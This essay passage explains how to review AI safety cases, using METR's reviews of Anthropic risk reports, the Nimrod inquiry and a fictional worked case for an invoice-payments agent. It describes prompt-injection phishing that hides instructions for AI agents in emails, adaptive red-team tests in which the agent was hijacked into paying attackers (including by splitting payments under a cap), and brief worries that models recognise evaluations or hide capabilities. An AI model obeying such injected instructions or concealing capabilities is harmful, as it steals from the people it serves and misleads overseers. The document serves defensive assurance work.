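Checking dates is tedious but often productive. The reviewer lists the date and configuration of each important piece of evidence beside those in the claim, and looks for differences. The relevant date for METR's October review is July, so the review is not evidence about a model that Anthropic finished after July. The document under review may also change, so the reviewer should record which version she read. For example, METR expected Anthropic to revise its February report and published a second review to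 cover the planned changes, but it asked readers to refer to the first, which assessed the report as originally received.

The scope of a case includes material withheld from the reader. Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and examples that the company had withheld from the public led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of only the public version who assumed that the missing passages made no difference would have been too confident.

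The review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted parts of the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. Its comments led to minor changes that did not alter the conclusions.

Anthropic had already conceded some of the uncertainty. Its August report lists as limitations that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes and might recognise evaluations more often than it thinks. After engaging the METR reviewers, Anthropic also announced terms that would give independent evaluators more information.

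Anthropic has defended the redactions in another METR report, which covers how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, told the chair of a House of Commons committee on 4 December that the redactions protected commercially sensitive information that could help other developers move faster. White refused to give the committee the missing material but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

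That is a reasonable ground for secrecy, but it leaves the reader with the same problem. She can still ask whether anyone independent has read the withheld passages, and whether reading them made that person more or less confident in the conclusion. The company could answer both questions without disclosing anything sensitive.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) shows how better review terms help. METR received a private version of the August report and extensive other data. It could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The safety margin might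 therefore be shrinking, which an owner who read only the headline about low risk would miss.

### Nimrod and the unfinished hazard log

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the case with a Ministry of Defence project team, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in the Nimrod Review (2009) that fuel had probably escaped during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot duct. He found that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

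The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case had largely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had been flying for about 30 years. They were therefore documenting a conclusion they already held, and the work became form-filling. But an aircraft with a rare and fatal fault can also fly for decades. Earlier flights were also no evidence about the risks of air-to-air refuelling, which engineers only added in the 1980s.

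When BAE presented the work as finished, about 40% of the hazards in the hazard log were still open and about 30% had no classification. A reader of the log could have seen this without knowing anything about fuel systems. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE did not tell its customer the scale of the problem, and QinetiQ signed off the work without having read BAE's reports.

RobotCorp's team left a larger share of its defeaters unresolved, but it said so and limited its conclusion to match. The reviewer should check that the summary matches the record. A simple way is to count the defeaters by status, then read the reasons for closing any resolved in the week before approval, when the pressure to finish was greatest.

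She should be equally suspicious of a record with no unresolved issues. The RobotCorp paper warns of "pathological coherence", in which an argument fits together only because its authors have left out whatever didn't fit. It suggests asking whether they excluded awkward facts or played down the views of experts who disagreed, and whether the case became coherent only when someone narrowed the boundary of the system. The email agent's first case, for example, would look coherent if its author had declared the browser to be a separate product.

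The paper also proposes checking whether the person who signs understands the case. In a "Personal Understanding Statement", the decision maker sets out which parts she can explain and defend herself, and which she takes on trust and why. She also lists what she doesn't understand and whether the decision depends on it. In one suggested exercise, assessors see whether she can challenge a plausible but logically flawed piece of AI-generated text. Even a crude test of this kind could have exposed an adviser who had not read the reports. The team designed such tests for RobotCorp, but nobody has taken them yet, so it isn't known whether they distinguish real understanding from a good performance.

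### Does the case guide the work or excuse it?

Feakins and colleagues argue that much of the research on safety cases for frontier AI could lead to the same kind of paperwork. In the approach they criticise, a developer tests a finished model and argues that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing dangerous enough to block release. They contrast this with aerospace, where engineers reduce the chance of harm through decisions they make throughout development. Tests are only part of the argument that an aircraft is safe, and it isn't enough that the aircraft didn't crash during them.

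Feakins and colleagues want the safety case to begin with the design and continue until the system is retired. The developer first identifies the hazards and removes those it can. It then makes the others less likely or less severe, and records who accepts the remaining risk. A developer worried about a model's knowledge of weapons might change how it trains the model, add safeguards at release and then monitor the model's use, with evidence for each stage. Feakins and colleagues say that the safety case's history in other industries is no reason to adopt it if frontier developers borrow only the name and not this process.

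The best reply is that somebody has to decide whether to deploy, using the evidence available at the time. A company that rents a finished model can't change how it was trained, but it can still remove a tool, lower a limit or refuse to deploy. Those choices account for much of an agent's risk. A careful process also doesn't guarantee a safe result, so a developer with excellent records of its design decisions would still have to test the finished agent by attacking it.

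RobotCorp offers some support for this reply. Its team reports that working on the case changed the system, the decision and the argument, and that the analysis drove the engineering. But the company was imaginary and some of the people running the trial had developed the method, so it shows only that a case can have this effect. Feakins and colleagues also concede part of the point, accepting that the researchers they criticise test rigorously and don't set out to write confirmatory documents. They also expect many of the quantitative methods used in other industries to work poorly for frontier AI.

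The reply is convincing for a buyer who is still free to say no. It is less convincing for the developer, who chose the training methods and could have started the case before using them. Either way, a reviewer can ask what the company changed because of the case. If the authors can't name a permission they removed, a limit they lowered or a release they delayed, they probably wrote the case to justify a decision already made. Comparing the date of the first draft with the date the company announced the launch may settle whether they did.

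### Symptoms and questions

| Symptom | Question that exposes it |
|---|---|
| A key word in the claim could mean several things. | Does every step still follow with the full definition in place of the word? |
| An unfinished case comes with a precise confidence figure. | Which controls exist today, and how many defeaters are open? |
| A long test report is joined to the claim by one sentence. | Why should the deployed agent behave like the one that was tested? |
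| The results are good, but a bad agent might have done as well. | What result would have made the authors withdraw the claim? |
| Reviewers accept the conclusion for reasons the authors didn't give. | What change would make the conclusion fail, and does the case name it? |
| Passages are missing from the public version. | Who independent has read them, and did they become more or less confident? |
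| The evidence is older than the claim, or the agent has a memory. | What has changed or accumulated since the tests? |
| The summary reads as finished, but the record of objections does not. | Which objections are still open, and who agreed to live with them? |
| The company announced the launch before anyone drafted the case. | What did the company change because of the case? |

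## A complete worked case for a payments agent

The payments agent in this case has different limits from the one in earlier examples. The company, the agent and all the test results are fictional, but the threat is real. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that Sublime Security observed a campaign on 22 October 2026 that sent fake invoices for around $88,000, typically to financial controllers. The emails contained instructions for AI agents in characters invisible to human readers.

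### The deployment

The agent reads suppliers' emails, matches each invoice to an order and prepares the payment. It handles invoices of up to 2,000 euros, and staff pay the larger ones. About 20 invoices a month come from suppliers the company has never paid before, so the agent can't do its job if it may only pay accounts on an approved list.

It has four controls:

- The vendor trained the model to resist injected instructions.
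- A classifier scans every email and attachment.
- An employee approves any payment above 500 euros, on a screen that shows the exact account and amount.
- The payment service, a conventional program outside the model, refuses any payment above 2,000 euros.

The agent opens each email in a new session with an empty memory. It can't edit supplier records or change anyone's permissions.

In both example claims that Hsu and colleagues wrote for their Profiles, the out-of-scope statement is longer than the claim. This case leaves out fraud by employees, emails from a real supplier's stolen mailbox, data leaks, and fake invoices that contain no instructions for the agent. The company has to deal with those separately.

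The finance director owns the agent. Before anyone tested it, she decided that the expected loss must not exceed 8,000 euros a year if the claim is right, and that the company must not lose more than 30,000 euros in a quarter even if the claim is wrong.

### The test

The testers first had to define a successful attack. *GreyZone* (2026), a collection of attack scenarios for AI applications, includes one in which a note on an invoice is meant to make a banking assistant pay someone called Alice instead of the real vendor. The attack succeeds only if the payment is executed. In one run, the assistant selected Alice and asked the user to confirm, but the run ended before the assistant submitted the payment, so the attack had not succeeded.

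The company's testers adopted this rule and also counted the fraudulent payments that an approver stopped.

The testers wrote 2,000 scenarios, each with a different supplier and invoice, to keep the attempts close to independent. In each scenario, the attacker could practise up to 20 times on a private copy of the model and classifier, revising the email after every try. The attacker then sent one final email to the complete system. Only that email counted, so one attempt in the test corresponds to one hostile email in deployment.

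In the company's test, nine final emails got the agent to submit a fraudulent payment. Five of these payments were above 500 euros and went to an approver, who stopped three. The other six attacks succeeded.

The company expects about 500 hostile emails a year. If each success costs the full 2,000 euros, the test result implies:

| | Best estimate | One-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per hostile email | 0.3% | 0.59% |
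| Successes in a year | 1.5 | about 3 |
| Chance of at least one | 78% | 95% |
| Expected yearly loss | 3,000 euros | about 6,000 euros |

The upper bound meets the director's first limit. The figure of 500 hostile emails is only the company's estimate, because nobody can count the ones that go unnoticed. If there were 1,000, the expected loss at the upper bound would be about 12,000 euros.

### The claim

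The product team's draft began with the claim "the agent will not be hijacked". This was already false, since the agent had been hijacked six times in the test, or nine times counting payments that an approver stopped. Even on the best estimate, the company will probably lose money to at least one attack within a year.

The figures do support this claim:

> During 2027, fewer than six in 1,000 hostile emails from an outside attacker who can only send email will make the agent pay an account the attacker chose. No such email will cost the company more than 2,000 euros.

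The claim leaves out the number of hostile emails. If the company receives more than it expects, it might lose more money even though the claim is true.

### The argument

Hsu and colleagues want every entry in a Profile to show whether it came from measurement, the running configuration, a signed document or a statement by a named owner. The tree below does the same for its evidence. Numbers mark claims, and letters mark sideclaims.

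- **1.** The claim above. *It follows from a limit on how often attacks succeed (1.1) and a limit on what each one costs (1.2).*
  - **1.1.** Fewer than six in 1,000 hostile emails make the agent pay an attacker. *This follows by statistical inference from the test.*
    - **1.1.1.** Six of 2,000 adaptive attempts succeeded. *Measured: the testers compared the bank ledger before and after each attempt.*
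    - **1.1.2.** Six successes in 2,000 attempts put the rate below 0.59% at 95% confidence. *Calculated.*
    - **1.1a.** The attempts were close to independent. *Measured: the six successes came from six scenarios and used four techniques.*
    - **1.1b.** The testers were at least as capable as the attackers the company will face in 2027. *Partly measured: with the classifier and approval switched off, they succeeded in 58 of 400 attempts.*
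    - **1.1c.** Approvers will be as careful in use as they were in the test. *Owner's word.*
    - **1.1d.** The agent in use is the one the testers attacked. *Configuration: version numbers of the model, classifier and tools.*
  - **1.2.** No hostile email costs more than 2,000 euros. *This follows if every payment passes through a service that enforces the limit.*
    - **1.2.1.** All the agent's payments go through the payment service. *Configuration: only the service holds the bank credentials.*
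    - **1.2.2.** The payment service limits each failure to 2,000 euros. *Configuration and measurement: the code, and a log of refused test payments.*
    - **1.2a.** A hostile email can't make the agent cost the company money in any other way. *Configuration: the agent's list of permissions.*

Sideclaim 1.2a is easy to overlook. If the agent could edit supplier records, an injection could make it replace a supplier's bank details without making a payment. Staff would then pay the supplier's next large invoice into the attacker's account, and the cap would not apply.

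The 58 successes behind sideclaim 1.1b show that the testers could beat a weaker version of the system, but not that they were as skilled as the best criminals.

### Four defeaters

The reviewers raised four objections. The record below is a shortened form of the card that Gohar and colleagues propose.

| | Node | Defeater | Source | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 1.2.2 | Many small payments evade the cap. | One of the six successful attacks | Change the design. | Mitigated |
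| D2 | 1.1b | The attack set is dated. | Published research and a recent campaign | Narrow the claim. | Mitigated in part |
| D3 | 1.1c | Approvers stop reading. | Published experiment | Accept the doubt. | Residual |
| D4 | 1.1d | The supplier updates the model. | Vendor's release history | Suspend and retest. | Open, with a trigger |

**D1 (small payments).** One successful email got the agent to make nine payments of 480 euros to the same account. Each payment was below both the approval threshold and the cap, but together they cost 4,320 euros. The author had called the cap a limit on each failure, but the code applied it to each payment.

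Criminals currently ask for much more than the agent's cap. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, September 2026) describes a campaign of more than a million emails that told accounts departments to pay nearly $50,000. The agent could not have made that payment, but someone who learns about the cap will ask for smaller sums.

The company therefore changed the payment service so that it adds up the payments in each session. Once the total passes 500 euros, an employee has to approve any further payment, and at 2,000 euros the service stops. This works because the agent opens only one email per session.

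An attacker could still resend an email that worked. The service therefore also caps total payments to accounts that staff have not verified at 10,000 euros a month. The most the company can lose in a quarter is then 30,000 euros, which meets the director's second limit. Without the cap, 125 successful emails in a quarter could cost 250,000 euros.

The new rules can only refuse payments, but a refusal might lead the agent to try something else. The testers therefore reran the nine attacks that had produced a fraudulent payment, ten times each. No run led to a loss of more than 2,000 euros.

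**D2: an outdated attack set.** *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports that, across seven agents, the original injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks, while injections revised over up to 64 attempts succeeded on 31% to 95%. On tasks where the attacker wanted to change something in an application, which is closer to making a payment, the revised injections still succeeded 8% to 91% of the time.

The company's testers revised their attacks, but they started from techniques that were public at the end of October 2026, so their search may never reach a technique that nobody has thought of yet.

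The team narrowed the claim by shortening its period from a year to a quarter, so that attackers have less time to develop something new. They did not limit it to techniques known in October, because that would make the claim easier to defend without reducing the company's losses, which are the same whichever technique the attacker uses. The testers will update their starting set before each renewal. If a new technique works in the meantime, the loss still counts against the claim.

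**D3: approvers.** Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task. Partway through, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests.

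Anthropic was explaining why it had replaced most approvals with a classifier, and the testers were not protecting their own projects. Finance staff may be more careful with their employer's money. But the company's approvers knew a test was under way, and stopping three of five payments is weak evidence of how they will behave in March.

The team calculated that approving everything would have let all nine attacks succeed, a rate of 0.45% with an upper bound of about 0.78%. The expected loss would be about 7,800 euros a year, just within the director's limit, so she can accept the doubt.

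A more cautious author would not count approval as a defence and would claim fewer than eight in 1,000 from the start. The team kept the lower figure on the condition that the company plants false payments every month to test the approvers. If they miss more than half of these, the claim changes to fewer than eight in 1,000.

**Defeater D4 (a new model)** describes something that hasn't happened yet. Gohar and colleagues note that assurance frameworks typically have no way to revisit such objections when conditions change, which is one reason their card records a trigger. Barrett and colleagues call such doubts "contextual" because they come from outside the system and its developer may be unable to control them. Monitoring the system in use is one way to manage them.

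Here the trigger is in the code. The payment service checks the model's version number at the start of each session. If the number has changed, the service refuses all payments to unverified accounts. The check works only if the vendor changes the number with every update, so the company made that a condition of the contract.

### How confident the assessors are

The 95% confidence figure accounts for chance variation in the 2,000 attempts, but not for a new technique in February or a hidden similarity between the attacks. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) keeps statistical doubt in the claim and treats doubts about assumptions as defeaters. The assessors then give a second confidence figure that allows for both. According to the paper, calculating this second figure is a research topic, and in many cases the figure will probably be a qualitative judgement.

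The company's assessors gave figures between 80% and 90% and settled on about 85%. The remaining 15% matters more than the failure rate. At the upper bound, the expected loss for a quarter is about 1,500 euros, and a 15% chance of losing the full 30,000 euros would add 4,500 euros. That is a worst case, but without the monthly limit the same calculation would add 37,500 euros.

### The statement to sign

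> I approve configuration 8 of the payments agent for use from 1 January to 31 March 2027. I understand that some hostile emails may succeed. In a test, 6 of 2,000 attacks did. The assessors are about 85% confident that fewer than six in 1,000 will make the agent pay an attacker, and the payment service limits the loss from any one email to 2,000 euros. If we receive 125 hostile emails this quarter, I should allow for a loss of about 1,500 euros and an even chance of at least one successful attack. If the assessors are wrong, we could lose up to 30,000 euros. I accept the doubt that approvers may stop reading, which could raise the expected loss to about 2,000 euros. I have not approved the agent as a defence against dishonest staff, stolen supplier mailboxes or ordinary fake invoices. My approval ends immediately if the model, tools, permissions or limits change, or if we discover a third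 fraudulent payment.
>
> Finance director, 18 December 2026

The director chose the third payment because one or two would be unsurprising. If the true rate were at the upper bound, 125 hostile emails would produce three or more successes only about 4% of the time.

### The model changes

On 9 February 2027, the vendor withdraws the old model and replaces it with a new version. The payment service detects the new version number and stops paying unverified accounts.

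Hsu and colleagues describe the same event at a bank, where an agent handles payments that need correcting. The bank suspends the agent's Profile until it has been retested, and the governance committee sees the change in its inventory the same day. The numbered tree lets the company suspend less than the whole Profile.

| Part of the argument | On 9 February | Work needed | On 3 March |
|---|---|---|---|
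| 1, the whole claim | Suspended | Everything below | Reissued with new figures, until 31 May |
| 1.1, the success rate | Suspended | A new adaptive test | Fewer than ten in 1,000 |
| 1.1a and 1.1b, the quality of the test | No longer relevant to the agent in use | Check both again for the new test | Supported |
| 1.1c, the approvers | Still a residual doubt | Keep planting false payments | Still a residual doubt |
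| 1.1d, the version in use | False | Record the new configuration | True of configuration 9 |
| 1.2, the cost limit | Stands | None, unless the limit changes | 1,500 euros per email |

The cost limit still holds because nothing in that branch depends on the model. While the rate claim is suspended, the agent still pays suppliers whose accounts staff have verified, and staff pay the others themselves. Asking employees to approve every payment would be easier to arrange, but judging by Anthropic's figures, they would probably soon stop reading the requests.

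The accounts team wants the agent back in full use immediately because the company has found no fraudulent payments since January. That record is weak evidence that the agent is safe. The company has probably received about 55 hostile emails in that time, and an agent with a 2% chance of failing on each one would have a one-in-three chance of resisting them all.

The testers start by replaying the 2,000 final emails from the first test, which takes a day. Only one succeeds. The attackers had tuned those emails to the old model, so the replay is a static test and the emails can't be treated as a fresh sample. Treating them as one would give an upper bound of 0.24% and make the new model look better than the old one. The replay would have been useful if many of the emails had succeeded, because the company would have known at once that something was wrong.

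The new adaptive test takes two weeks. This time 13 emails get the agent to submit a fraudulent payment, approvers stop two of the payments, and 11 attacks succeed. The estimated success rate is 0.55%, still below the limit of six in 1,000, but the upper bound is about 0.91%, so the test no longer supports that limit with 95% confidence.

Lee and colleagues offer a pattern for arguing that a system "remains acceptably safe" after an update. Part of the argument is that the new version shows no statistically significant deterioration on safety benchmarks. The new model would pass that check, even though the measured rate of successful attacks has nearly doubled. If both versions were equally vulnerable, the 17 successful attacks would split at least this unfavourably for the new one about 17% of the time, which most statisticians would not call significant. A small number of successes can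 rarely prove that a model has become worse, so the company should compare the new result with the limit in the claim as well as the old result.

At the new upper bound, the company should expect up to 4.6 successes a year. With a cap of 2,000 euros, the expected loss would be about 9,100 euros, which is above the director's limit. She lowers the cap to 1,500 euros rather than wait for a better classifier. That reduces the expected loss to about 6,800 euros, or 7,700 if approvers stop nothing. Staff must now pay invoices between 1,500 and 2,000 euros by hand.

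Changing the cap means changing the payment service, so the testers also repeat their checks of node 1.2.2. The assessors update the entry for D4 with the test result and leave it open because the vendor will release another model.

The director then signs a new statement for the period to 31 May. It gives a limit of ten in 1,000, a cap of 1,500 euros, an expected loss of about 1,700 euros for the quarter and roughly a two-in-three chance of at least one successful attack. The company keeps the old statement and its evidence so anyone who later investigates a January payment can see which model made it and which limits applied.
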